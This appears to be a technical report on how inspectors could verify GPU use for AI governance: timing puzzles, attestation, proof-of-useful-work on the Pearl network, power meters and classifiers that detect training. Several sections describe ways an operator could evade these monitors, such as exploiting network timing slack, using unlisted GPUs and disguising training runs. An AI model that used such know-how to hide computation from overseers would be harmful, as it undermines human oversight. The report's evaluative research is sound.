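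The verifier also controls the clock, but it may not control the network between itself and the GPU. Suppose a puzzle takes 60 milliseconds, the network trip takes 2, and the verifier allows 10 for it. The GPU can then spend 68 milliseconds on each puzzle and still appear to run at full speed, which leaves about 12% of its capacity free. The verifier should therefore base the allowance on the shortest possible network trip. As with other timing errors, longer puzzles reduce the effect.

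Monfared and colleagues note that response times could reveal roughly what else the GPU is running. To protect privacy, they suggest padding, random delays or added noise, but any of these would make the network allowance larger or the measurements less precise.

In their own experiments with the hash puzzle and the delay function, a program on the host sent the puzzles and timed them with CUDA events rather than an outside clock. CUDA events are time stamps that the GPU records and its driver reports. This is fine for finding out whether a language model slows the puzzle down, but in a real inspection the operator would control those time stamps. The results therefore don't show how well the hash puzzle works when the verifier has to time it over a network.

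### GPUs missing from the list

The puzzles can only measure GPUs that the verifier knows about. If 1,000 listed GPUs each have at most 5% of their capacity free, together they can do at most as much hidden work as 50 full GPUs. 200 unlisted GPUs could do four times as much, and a more accurate puzzle would not reduce that. Unlisted GPUs could also solve puzzles meant for listed ones, which would undermine the group test.

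The list also has to cover whole chips. If the operator splits an H100 into seven instances, a test run inside one doesn't bound how much work the other six are doing.

No timing test can show that the list is complete, so the verifier needs other evidence, such as manufacturers' sales records or inspectors' chip counts. This matters less to a renter, who only needs to check the GPU they are paying for.

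### Four trust settings

How much of this the verifier has to take on faith depends on which parts of the operator's machine it can trust. Monfared and colleagues distinguish four settings:

| Setting | What the verifier trusts | How this helps |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted host and GPU | No part of the machine | It doesn't, so the verifier has only the answers and their timing |
| Protected area on the host | A sealed-off part of the host's processor | This part can create salts and log answers next to the GPU |
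| Confidential computing | The manufacturer's secure mode on both host and GPU | The mode keeps the job confidential and gives basic protection to telemetry |
| Trusted host | The whole host, for example because it resists tampering | The host can send the puzzles to the GPU itself |

A trusted clock beside the GPU would largely remove the network problem. Ivanov and colleagues put the delay on the link between host and GPU at about 500 nanoseconds, thousands of times shorter than the 2 milliseconds in the example above. But the verifier cannot learn from any of the settings how fast the best program is or whether the list of GPUs is complete.

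The settings with more trust are also hard to achieve. Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. Their examples of a trusted host are computers at the edge of a network and systems under a state's own control. In those cases the people who run the server are trusted and the GPU is suspect, perhaps because a foreign company made it. An inspector usually trusts the GPU but not the people who run the server.

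### What happened to earlier timing tests

For about two decades, computer security researchers have used timing to judge untrusted machines. In *software-based attestation*, a verifier tests whether a machine is running the right program by sending it a random challenge, which the machine uses to compute a checksum over its own memory or code. The verifier checks both the checksum and how long the machine took to return it. An altered program should need extra steps to produce the right checksum, so its answer should come late. Like the GPU puzzles, this method assumes that a machine busy with anything else can't answer as fast.

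An early scheme called SWATT reads the entire memory in a pseudorandom order. Ivanov and colleagues say that covering all of it takes far too long on large systems. Pioneer checks only its own code, then uses that code to examine other programs. Seshadri and colleagues used Pioneer to build a detector for rootkits (malicious software that hides inside an operating system), and it found every publicly known rootkit for the version of Linux they used.

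Pioneer relies on much the same assumptions as the GPU puzzles. The verifier must know the machine's exact processor and clock speed, and the machine must not contact any other computer during the test. Seshadri and colleagues suggest connecting the machine to the verifier with a single cable. This is reasonable for one computer but much harder for a GPU that normally works with thousands of others.

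SAGE, presented at the USENIX Annual Technical Conference in 2023, extended the method to GPUs. Its verifier runs in a protected area of the host's processor, and its results are reliable only if the GPU's hardware and driver can be trusted. These are stronger assumptions than Monfared and colleagues make in their hardest setting. The checksum fills all 108 of the A100's processing blocks to leave no room for other computation.

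In 100 runs, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which they estimate would falsely flag an honest GPU about 0.5% of the time. They then added a single instruction that does nothing. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, above the threshold of 0.4964, so the test could detect a slowdown of less than 1%.

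This precision requires the verifier to recompute the checksum, which took 102 seconds on an Intel processor for half a second of GPU work. A hash puzzle takes about half a millisecond to check. The design also requires that no GPU capacity be left over, but the version of SAGE with an important extra defence reached only 75% of the GPU's peak. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the lack of a suitable instruction on the A100 and believe that manufacturers could fix it.

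Researchers have found weaknesses in this family of tests. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) presented attacks on leading schemes of the time in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*. In 2012, El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues wrote that earlier software-based methods "lack concrete security guarantees". In *Conqueror*, which describes a later scheme for the same purpose, Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi report that researchers had found ways to defeat Pioneer, and that Pioneer's design didn't account for an attacker who controls the layer of software beneath the operating system.

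Designers mostly responded with new schemes, such as Conqueror, and more explicit assumptions. SAGE's designers added a defence or an assumption for each known type of attack. Work on small devices also continued, and Surminski describes RealSWATT, a version for devices that must react within strict time limits. Each new scheme may have answered the attacks known at the time, but that doesn't prove it secure in general.

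The GPU puzzles may tolerate mistakes about maximum speed better than attestation does. A few extra instructions can defeat an attestation checksum, so its designers have to know the fastest possible time almost exactly. If a puzzle's assumed maximum is 5% too low, the verifier misses about 5% of the chip's capacity, but the rest of the estimate still holds. Outsourcing, however, can make the whole result worthless in both kinds of test.

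### The missing error rates

Ivanov and colleagues set a threshold and estimated how often an honest GPU would exceed it, but Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and report neither false-positive nor false-negative rates. Monfared and colleagues also say their measurements are not meant to provide cryptographic proof of correct execution, and describe them as "heuristic indicators of usage".

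Their data allow a rough estimate for the residency test, which gave the clearest result. Suppose half of the 550 measurements came from runs with the block in the GPU's own memory, and the threshold lies in the gap between those runs and the rest. There would then be no false alarms in 275 runs, which is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1%. With one check a minute on average, a 1% rate would mean about 14 false alarms per GPU per day. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take many more runs, on many GPUs and at different temperatures.

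False negatives are harder to measure because they depend on what the operator does. In the published experiments, nobody was trying to hide the competing work. Monfared and colleagues claim that other work is detectable "even under optimized schedules", but give no detection rate to support this. A convincing test would need a separate team to try to pass while doing hidden work, and even then the result would apply only to the methods that team tried.

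### Probes on untrusted hardware

In their introduction, Kimpson, Baker and Graham raise the more basic objection that schemes like the one by Monfared and colleagues "run their probes on the operator's own untrusted hardware". They prefer to study sensors physically separate from the chips.

The objection is much more damaging for an inspector than for a renter. An operator can forge a counter reading but not the hashing behind a run of valid answers, so the verifier can trust that some machine did the work. But the verifier can't tell from the answers alone which machine did it or how much more that machine could have done.

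Monfared and colleagues describe the tests as a complement to attestation and other safeguards, not as sufficient on their own. They leave open how a full protocol would deal with operators who adapt to it. Kimpson and colleagues likewise recommend combining power readings with other evidence.

Combining methods works best when they don't share the same weakness. A direct cable can help show which GPU answered, and a power meter can show that a supposedly idle machine is drawing more power than it should, but neither can find a hidden data centre.

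## What does the measurement cost in power and throughput?

Every puzzle uses electricity and GPU time that could have gone to other work. The amount depends on the kind of test and how long it runs. For some GPUs, another method gives the same assurance with fewer resources.

### Ten minutes with each test

Monfared and colleagues measured the overhead of their four tests in ten-minute runs. The GPU ran only language models in the baseline run, and language models plus one of the tests in each of the other runs. The hash puzzle, the matrix puzzle and the delay function ran continuously, while the residency checks came after random waits of up to two minutes, or about ten times per run. The team recorded average power draw, average memory use, and tokens per second relative to the baseline.

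The paper plots the results as bar charts, and its text gives only the ordering. The three continuous tests raised power draw, used significant memory and noticeably slowed the language models. The residency test used a lot of memory but had almost no effect on power or speed.

A busy chip uses most of its extra power to switch circuits and move data, and a continuous puzzle keeps it doing both. The puzzle also competes with the language model for cores and memory bandwidth, so the model generates tokens more slowly. The residency test mostly keeps a block of data in memory. The GPU has to refresh its memory whether or not the contents are useful, so storing the block takes almost no extra power. If a one-second check runs every minute, the GPU spends less than 2% of its time on checks.

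The residency test has little effect on throughput only if the operator doesn't need the memory. Monfared and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that keeping the block in place greatly slows a model that needs the space, which they count as a deterrent to cheating. But it would slow an honest operator's model just as much. Suppose an 80 GB card runs a model that takes up 16 GB. The other 64 GB can hold the context of customers' conversations, and the GPU generally produces more tokens per second when it can handle more conversations at once. A 60 GB block would leave only 4 GB for that context, a sixteenth of the space.

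The paper's statements about the matrix puzzle also seem to conflict. One passage recommends it over the hash puzzle to reduce power consumption, while another describes its power overhead as consistently high. Both can be true, because tensor cores do more arithmetic per joule, but a GPU running them at full load still draws close to its maximum power. The verifier gains nothing from the extra arithmetic, so the relevant quantities are the power drawn and the length of the test.

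### From duty cycle to megawatts

The average extra power of a test is

$$\Delta P = d\,(P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{otherwise}})$$

where $d$ is the *duty cycle*, the share of time the test is running. $P_{\text{test}}$ is the GPU's power draw during the test, and $P_{\text{otherwise}}$ is what it would have drawn in that time without the test.

The company io.net runs a network through which owners rent out their GPUs. Every hour, it tests available GPUs with a proof-of-work puzzle to check that they exist and perform as their owners claim. Owners can normally expect this to load their machines for no more than 15 minutes an hour, a duty cycle of at most 25%.

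*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that the H100s in the Kestrel supercomputer drew 72.5 W on average when idle and about 695 W when running Linpack, a standard benchmark that solves large systems of equations. The H100's rated power is 700 W. Argon2id probably draws less than Linpack because it spends much of its time waiting for memory, so the results below are closer to upper limits than to typical values.

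With io.net's limit, an otherwise idle H100 would use

$$0.25 \times (695 - 72.5) \approx 156 \text{ W}$$

more on average. For 100,000 of them, that is about 16 MW.

For a busy GPU, the estimate starts from the power it draws while working. *The 1/W Law* (2026) fits a curve to measurements of an H100 serving language models, with 300 W at the low end and 600 W as the nominal level. If the GPU switches from work that draws 600 W to solving puzzles, its power draw rises by only 95 W during the test. The table compares four schedules. Its first two rows use the test lengths calculated earlier for a GPU that solves 80 puzzles a minute.

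| Time spent on puzzles | Duty cycle | Extra power per idle H100 | 100,000 idle H100s | 100,000 H100s busy at 600 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 seconds an hour (catches a halved solve rate) | 0.5% | 3 W | 0.3 MW | 0.04 MW |
| 12 minutes an hour (catches a 10% drop) | 20% | 125 W | 12 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 15 minutes an hour (io.net's limit) | 25% | 156 W | 16 MW | 2.4 MW |
| All the time | 100% | 623 W | 62 MW | 9.5 MW |

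A short test takes very little power and GPU time, but 17 seconds of puzzles don't limit what the GPU does for the rest of the hour. Running puzzles continuously on idle GPUs uses nearly as much power as running them all at full load.

These figures are for the chips alone. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres. If the rest of the building's power use rose in proportion, 16 MW would become 39 MW. The true figure is probably well below that, because much of the networking and storage equipment runs anyway, though cooling does rise with the load.

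The verifier can save energy by choosing easier puzzles, since each solution carries the same statistical weight regardless of difficulty. Detecting a halved rate takes 23 solutions. For the matrix puzzle at a difficulty of 10, each solution takes about 86 seconds, so all 23 take 33 minutes and use about 340 watt-hours of extra energy on an idle H100. At a difficulty of 3, all 23 take about 15 seconds and use less than 3 watt-hours. The operator has to send 23 matrix products in both cases, about 99 GB in total, but with the easier puzzles it produces them all within 15 seconds, so the network becomes the bottleneck.

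### Lost time costs more than electricity

The last column of the table understates the power needed to test busy GPUs because it leaves out the work that the puzzles displace. Suppose 100,000 H100s serve customers around the clock at 600 W each, for a total of 60 MW. If each one stops for 15 minutes an hour to solve puzzles, the fleet draws only 2.4 MW more but gets a quarter less work done. To make up for this, the operator would need about 33,000 more GPUs, and testing those in the same way would bring the total to about 83 MW. Testing therefore adds about 23 MW, which is more than for the idle fleet, and the operator also has to buy the extra chips.

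If the puzzles run alongside the language model instead, as in the ten-minute experiment, a GPU already drawing 600 W can draw at most 100 W more before it reaches its rated power. The main effect is then slower answers for customers.

The lost GPU time costs far more than the electricity. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) lists rental prices on the marketplace vast.ai at the end of May 2026, when the cheapest H100 cost $1.47 an hour and the median was $4.18. At the lowest price, a quarter of a year's GPU time is worth about $3,200. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, testing on the same schedule would add about $140 a year to the electricity cost of an idle H100 and directly add about $20 to that of a busy one.

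This may be why io.net never runs its proof-of-work test on rented GPUs, a policy stated on the *Workers* page of its documentation. A separate "proof of timelock", which checks that a machine is still up, can run on them. Skipping the proof-of-work test is sensible for a rental network, because a customer who gets poor service will presumably complain. But a treaty inspector couldn't accept this policy, since an operator could exempt its GPUs from testing by renting them itself.

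### Is it cheaper to switch the GPU off?

An operator that has no use for a GPU can switch it off, and the verifier can confirm this with a trusted meter on the power supply. A chip without power can't compute anything, so the verifier doesn't need to know the fastest puzzle program, collect hundreds of solutions or check which GPU answered.

Switching off also saves the power that idle machines use. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) puts the idle draw of an H100 server at 2–3 kW, including its processors, fans and networking. This is a rough estimate, and the paper is unclear about the server's size. It labels the machine as having two GPUs but assumes 5,600 W under load, which would fit eight GPUs at 700 W each. If each server holds eight GPUs, 100,000 idle H100s would fill 12,500 servers and draw 25–38 MW. Running puzzles for 15 minutes an hour would raise that to roughly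 41–53 MW, while switching the servers off would cut it to almost nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a rule that limits use without banning it. If 1,000 GPUs may run at only half their combined capacity, the operator can switch off 500 and run the other 500 freely. Puzzles would make sense only if the operator needed all 1,000 to stay on, perhaps because its model is too large for the memory of 500.

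So puzzles need a reason for the chip to stay on, and io.net has one because its customers expect to start work soon after they hire a machine. The company requires GPUs to remain idle until they are hired, according to another of its documentation pages, *Device Utilization Threshold*. Since November 2024, an H100 that is available for hire may show at most 5% utilisation, and many gaming cards at most 20%. The company can block owners who exceed the limit and take away some of their rewards.

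A verifier enforcing the 5% limit with a hash puzzle would need about 4,100 solutions to keep the false-positive and false-negative rates at 5% each. At 80 solutions a minute, this takes 51 minutes, far longer than io.net allows. With easier puzzles that take 0.06 seconds each, it takes about four minutes. Even then, the puzzle would have to fully occupy the same resource that the other work uses.

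The hourly test does catch some other use of the GPUs. io.net tells owners that a common error in the test occurs when the GPU can't allocate enough memory, possibly because another job is using it. The company also warns that a correctly configured machine will occasionally time out by chance, and advises owners to repeat the setup. A treaty inspector would probably need a more formal response to such false alarms.

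A renter has the clearest reason to spend power on puzzles, since they can't measure the speed of a GPU that is off. A short test at the start of the rental uses very little power or GPU time. For an inspector, puzzles are worth considering for reserve chips that must be ready at short notice, but chips that will stay idle for months are better switched off.

### What the solve times reveal

The puzzles also reduce privacy, because the solve times reveal the background load that the verifier is trying to measure. The messages contain no model or customer data.

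An hour of continuous puzzles at 80 a minute produces 4,800 solutions, which is enough to estimate the solve rate to within about 1.4%. Over several weeks, the verifier could learn when the operator's customers are most active, whether business is growing, and perhaps when a training run starts or fails. In the T4 experiments, the delays differed enough to tell a small language model from a larger one. A cloud company might not want a rival's government to have this information. If a renter runs the puzzles on a shared GPU, the results could also reveal other customers' habits.

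Adding random delays can hide what a GPU does in a single minute but not its pattern of use over a month, because the verifier can compensate by collecting more solutions. A hash puzzle's solve time has a standard deviation equal to its average. A random delay with the same standard deviation doubles the variance, so the verifier needs twice as many solutions, and about twice the energy, to reach the same accuracy.

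It might be better if a device that both sides trust timed the answers and reported only whether the GPU passed. The verifier would then know, for example, that other work took at most 20% of the resource, but not whether it took 3% or 18%. The two sides would have to agree on the threshold beforehand. If the operator has declared a GPU idle, there is little to protect, since an honest operator has no load to reveal.

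### Making the puzzle useful

The measurement would waste much less power and throughput if the GPU could solve puzzles by doing computation that someone wants anyway. A proof-of-work scheme that works this way is called a *proof of useful work*. Dwork and Naor hoped for something like this in their 1992 paper on junk mail.

There is a trivial version, in which the GPU does its ordinary work and solves an unrelated puzzle on the side. But this saves nothing, because an operator that cares only about the puzzle can skip the ordinary work. In *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, Ilan Komargodski and Omri Weinstein instead derive the puzzle from the steps of the useful computation itself. The operator wants the product $AB$ of two matrices with $n$ rows and columns, which it chooses itself. The scheme works as follows:

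1. The operator receives a fresh random seed. From this seed it derives four thin random matrices, $E_L$ and $F_L$ with $n$ rows and $r$ columns, and $E_R$ and $F_R$ with $r$ rows and $n$ columns, where $r$ is much smaller than $n$.
2. It multiplies them in pairs to get two full-sized noise matrices, $E = E_L E_R$ and $F = F_L F_R$, and adds these to its own matrices to get $A' = A + E$ and $B' = B + F$.
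3. It multiplies $A'$ by $B'$ in blocks of $r \times r$ entries. Each block of the result is a sum that builds up step by step, which produces $(n/r)^3$ intermediate blocks in total.
4. It hashes the intermediate blocks. A hash below the target counts as a solution, as in Hashcash.
5. It removes the noise to recover the product it wanted:

$$AB = A'B' - AF - E(B + F)$$

The noise stops the operator from choosing matrices that are easy to multiply, such as two filled with zeros. If the noise were completely random, step 5 would need two more full-sized multiplications, so the honest operator would do three times the work. The thin matrices avoid this because multiplying by them takes little computation.

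They also create a problem when $A$ and $B$ are both zero, because $A'B'$ is then just $EF$, which the operator could compute from the thin matrices with little computation. The scheme therefore hashes the intermediate blocks instead of the final product. Each intermediate block depends on a product of two small blocks that look completely random, even when $A$ and $B$ are zero.

Komargodski and Weinstein claim an overhead factor of $1 + o(1)$, which means that the extra cost becomes negligible compared with the multiplication as the matrices grow. The noise takes six thin multiplications at $2n^2r$ FLOP each, compared with $2n^3$ for the main product, so the extra arithmetic is

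$$\frac{12n^2r}{2n^3} = \frac{6r}{n}$$

With $n = 32{,}768$ and $r = 64$, this is about 1.2%.

The measured overhead is much larger. The paper's program took between 7.8% and 34.3% longer than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, on 8-bit multiplications with the dimensions of layers in two large language models. (In one row, the percentages for cuBLAS and a second baseline appear to be swapped, but this doesn't change the range.) For the layer with the 34.3% overhead, the thin multiplications add only about 3% to the arithmetic. Most of the rest presumably comes from hashing and from moving the matrices to and from memory. The largest layer had the smallest overhead, as expected from the theory.

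The scheme's security rests on a conjecture that nobody can compute all the intermediate blocks much faster than by doing the full multiplication. The conjecture seems plausible, but it is so new that cryptographers have had little time to test it. The scheme also requires exact integer arithmetic. Some language models use 8-bit integers to answer prompts, but developers usually train models with floating-point numbers, a case Komargodski and Weinstein leave open. For now, the scheme is therefore better suited to answering prompts than to training, although training worries inspectors more.

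The basic version also has a privacy problem, because the proof includes $A$ and $B$, which could be a model's parameters and a customer's data. The paper suggests using a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince the verifier that the solution is valid without revealing the matrices. The operator would need one only for winning blocks, so the average overhead per multiplication could still be small.

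### What happened on the Pearl network

The cryptocurrency network Pearl runs this scheme, paying miners tokens for matrix multiplications. The AI company Together AI has promoted it as a way to earn tokens from training and inference at no additional cost. In a June 2026 preprint, Basu examined whether the miners do any AI work.

Pearl accepts any matrices whose entries are whole numbers from −64 to 64. Basu generated 20 proofs from random matrices, and all of them passed the network's verification procedure at reduced difficulty. A mining pool, which combines the work of many miners and shares the rewards, later accepted 44 solutions from Basu's own mining program. The scheme's designers would have expected this, because they let the miner choose the matrices. Pearl's reference mining code also fills its matrices with random numbers.

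To find out what miners run, Basu collected data on 8,012 machines in AlphaPool, a pool with about 21% of the network's computing power. Their speed suggests that all of them had GPUs that could run a language model. Basu then searched the text inside the dominant mining program and found 4,803 strings related to matrix mining but none related to common AI software. While mining, the program used only 2.7–3.7 GB of memory and less than 30% of the memory bandwidth, which suggests it wasn't running a large language model.

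Basu estimates that the whole network is equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards, draws 112 MW, and produces "zero useful AI computation". That is 350 W per card, the RTX 3090's rated power. Basu assumes that each card computes 75 trillion hashes per second, the bottom of the range given for this class of GPU. At 100 trillion, the network would be equivalent to 240,000 cards and draw 84 MW.

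The evidence doesn't fully support the claim of zero useful work. Basu's speed classes suggest that the 8,012 machines provide only about 5% of the network's computing power, much less than the pool's 21%. Basu also acknowledges that a search for text strings isn't conclusive, since programmers can remove or disguise them. But the economic argument for the claim is strong. Basu estimates that running a language model alongside the mining would cut a miner's earnings by 10–30%, and the network pays nothing extra for it, so it would be surprising if many miners did it.

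The preprint's profit figures are less reliable because it values the same token at $0.76 in some places and, judging by its totals, at about $0.21 in others.

Basu notes that Pearl's supporters might point to the marketplace planned in its white paper, where paying customers would supply the matrices, and to the cheaper language model that Together AI already offers, subsidised with mining revenue. Basu replies that the marketplace is still a plan and that the discounted model runs on Together AI's own GPUs, not the miners'. Both replies seem fair for the network in mid-2026, though a working marketplace could change that.

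Mining may also have made GPUs more expensive for people who weren't mining. After the dominant mining program came out in May 2026, rental prices for budget GPUs on vast.ai rose by about 38%. Prices for data-centre GPUs, which miners used less, rose by about 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes the 23-percentage-point difference to Pearl. This assumes that both groups' prices would otherwise have risen by the same percentage.

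### Useful work removes the ceiling

Unlike a Pearl miner, an operator with real customers already has matrices to multiply, so it can produce proofs from that work with an overhead of perhaps 8–34%, instead of stopping the work to solve puzzles. This could make the scheme attractive to a verifier who wants to know that a GPU is working, because the number of solutions gives a lower bound on the amount of matrix multiplication done.

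An inspector who wants to rule out hidden work needs a ceiling, and useful proofs don't provide one. An ordinary puzzle sets a ceiling because the effort is worthless for anything else, so whatever the GPU spends on puzzles it can't spend on training a model. With useful proofs, training the model could be what produces the solutions. Let $f$ be the share of the GPU's capacity that goes into proofs, and let $u$ be the share that goes into proofs made from undeclared work. Then

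$$\text{hidden work} \le (1 - f) + u$$

For an ordinary puzzle, $u$ is zero, so the limit on hidden work is the usual one. For useful proofs, $u$ could be anything up to $f$, so the limit could be as high as 100%.

To reduce $u$, the verifier would have to know where the matrices came from. Basu considers several ways to establish this for Pearl. A statistical test can distinguish evenly distributed random numbers from a model's parameters, but Basu found that a simple version fails against miners who imitate the right distribution. Secure hardware could certify the source of the matrices, but the verifier would again have to trust the manufacturer. A model's developer could also publish a signed fingerprint of its parameters, which each proof would have to match. This would suit a model that only answers prompts, because its parameters stay fixed. During training they change at every step,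 so the developer would have to keep issuing new fingerprints, and the verifier would need a way to check that each one followed from the last.

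## How well do power and current meters do instead?

A meter on a GPU's supply cable uses none of the chip's computing time and doesn't depend on its software. A verifier could use it to estimate how much computation ran or to identify what kind it was. The published evidence is much stronger for identifying the kind of computation, although nearly all the measurements come from single GPUs.

### How much computation ran?

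Every operation costs energy, so a verifier might hope to divide the energy used by the cost of one operation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues explain why this works badly. They write the GPU's power draw as

$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t)$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy per operation, and $P_0$ is the overhead, such as leakage, idle circuits and cooling. The meter records only $P$. A small amount of expensive computation can therefore look the same as a large amount of cheap computation.

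The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, how far the data travels on the chip, and the square of the supply voltage. Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on an A100 in 60 combinations of format, values and data location. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Format changed it by a factor of 13.5, the values by a factor of 1.9, and data location by 4%. The team couldn't control the machine's clock, so it took its figure for voltage, a factor of about 1.5, from the literature.

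Kimpson and colleagues express the uncertainty as one number, $\beta$, which is the largest amount of hidden computation that the power trace can't exclude, divided by the most the GPU could compute in the same period in the declared format. If $\beta$ is 0.2, hidden work could be as much as a fifth of the GPU's capacity in that format. $\beta$ can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. For example, an A100's peak rate is twice as high for 8-bit integers as for 16-bit floating-point numbers.

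Energy sets one limit on $\beta$. Suppose the operator declares $C_{\text{dec}}$ operations, and the verifier knows only that each took between $r_{\text{lo}}$ and $r_{\text{hi}}$. It also knows the overhead energy only to within a range of width $\Delta E_0$. It can raise an alarm only if the total exceeds the most that an honest run could have used. If the declared work was in fact cheap, the difference could have paid for hidden work. At a minimum cost of $r_{\text{hid}}$ per hidden operation, this gives

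$$C_{\text{hid}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})\,C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hid}}}$$

Let $h$ be the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work takes up, $F_{\max}$ its peak rate in the declared format, and $\Delta P_0$ the width of the overhead range in watts. Dividing by capacity gives the energy limit:

$$\beta \le h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{hid}}} + \frac{\Delta P_0}{r_{\text{hid}}\,F_{\max}}$$

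Time sets the other limit. The declared work occupies the GPU for at least a share $h$ of the period, so

$$\beta \le (1 - h)\,\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the peak rate of the hidden format divided by that of the declared one. More declared work leaves more energy unexplained but less time for anything else, so the worst case is where the two limits meet.

For 16-bit declared work on the A100, each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The overhead was between 59.8 and 101.0 W, depending mainly on whether the card was cold or had just run a heavy job. Hidden work used the least energy in 8-bit integers, at least 0.51 picojoules per operation. With these values, the energy limit is about $2.14h + 0.26$ and the time limit is $2(1-h)$. They meet at $h = 0.42$, where $\beta$ is 1.16. So when declared work fills 42% of the GPU, the meter can't rule out hidden work that exceeds the GPU's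 full capacity in the declared format.

A more precise meter wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one. It also assumes that some other method has confirmed that the declared work ran in the declared format.

The figure of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, since it assumes the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work, and perhaps no real program can combine all three. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of real runs on a second A100. Each pair had an honest run and a cheating run that did the same declared work and used the same total energy, and every cheating run passed the energy check. The largest amount of hidden computation was 0.41 of the GPU's capacity, alongside declared work that took up 0.22. The formula allows 0.72 for that amount of declared work. The true worst case is therefore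 between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be a weak limit.

### What would tighten the limit

The verifier can reduce $\beta$ if it knows more about the declared work, or if it can make assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case $\beta$ on the A100 |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
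| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it on its own GPUs at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two AI workloads that the team measured | 0.071 |
| The GPU was warm, with data loaded, the whole time | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work helps most in absolute terms, because the verifier no longer has to guess how much energy each declared operation used. The result depends on how closely the verifier's GPUs match the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2–3% between A100s and assumed a gap of 0.05 picojoules. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which they use to represent GPUs from different manufacturers, $\beta$ would be about 0.54. The verifier also needs to know the clock speed of the operator's GPU, since a different speed means a different voltage. Without the clock speed, $\beta$ stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues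 say that no method of observing the clock is ready for use, although an antenna beside the rack might eventually work.

The third row is an assumption about the operator's aims. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which accomplishes nothing. When the team ran a layer of a language model in 8-bit integers on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. That is a reasonable floor for similar AI work, but the team tested only two configurations and doesn't claim that all useful work uses as much energy. If the verifier assumes only that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as training usually does, $\beta$ falls from 1.16 to 0.66 without any rerunning.

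These differences matter for a large data centre. At their 16-bit peak, 10,000 A100s can do about $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations a day. If every one of them could hide the same share of its capacity, $10^{25}$ hidden operations would take about 32 days with a $\beta$ of 1.16, 90 days with 0.41 and 630 days with 0.059. These estimates simply scale up the result for one GPU. Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for many GPUs, because an operator could spread the declared work unevenly among them. They took their readings from the counter on the chip, whereas a meter on the supply would also record conversion losses and cooling, which would make the overhead less certain and $\beta$ larger.

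### Recognising training by its current

The verifier can look at how the current changes over time to find out what kind of work ran. A training step consists of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that works out how to adjust it, and an update of the parameters. Answering prompts requires only the forward pass.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cable of an H200. The coil picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, so it doesn't have to touch the circuit. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million samples a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, both training and answering prompts, and 25 other workloads, from sorting to an idle GPU.

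A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. The update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because it mostly waits for memory and draws less current than the passes around it. The very high sampling rate was unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second.

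The 97% may not hold for a real service, which spends much of its time generating text, because the inference recordings cover only the reading of prompts. The coil also can't detect steady current, so a verifier would need a different instrument to measure total energy or calculate $\beta$.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) instead used nine of the GPU's own counters, including power, temperature and memory use. They read these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It was also over 99% accurate on types of GPU it wasn't trained on, a test that Gargiulo and Kulp couldn't run with a single H200.

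Even so, it flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't training. At that rate, a GPU that only answered prompts would produce about 88 false flags a day if the verifier checked it every 30 seconds. The verifier would need to look for repeated flags before investigating.

### Disguised training, and who controls the signal

Both teams also tried to disguise training as other work. Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of four kinds of disguise and tested each kind with a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three kinds. For the fourth, diluted low-rank adaptation, it caught 48–88%, and adding a rule that detects the update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%.

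Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each one. In the last round, the attacker knew how the previous classifier worked, and the new classifier detected between 43% and 87% of disguises it hadn't seen. After training on examples of those disguises, it caught all of them. Disguised training spread over several GPUs was much easier to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because large models need many GPUs.

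An operator could keep the energy use of training from looking unusual by processing fewer tokens, though this would slow the training down. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will always reveal training, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. But a verifier with only a power reading doesn't know how many tokens the GPU processed.

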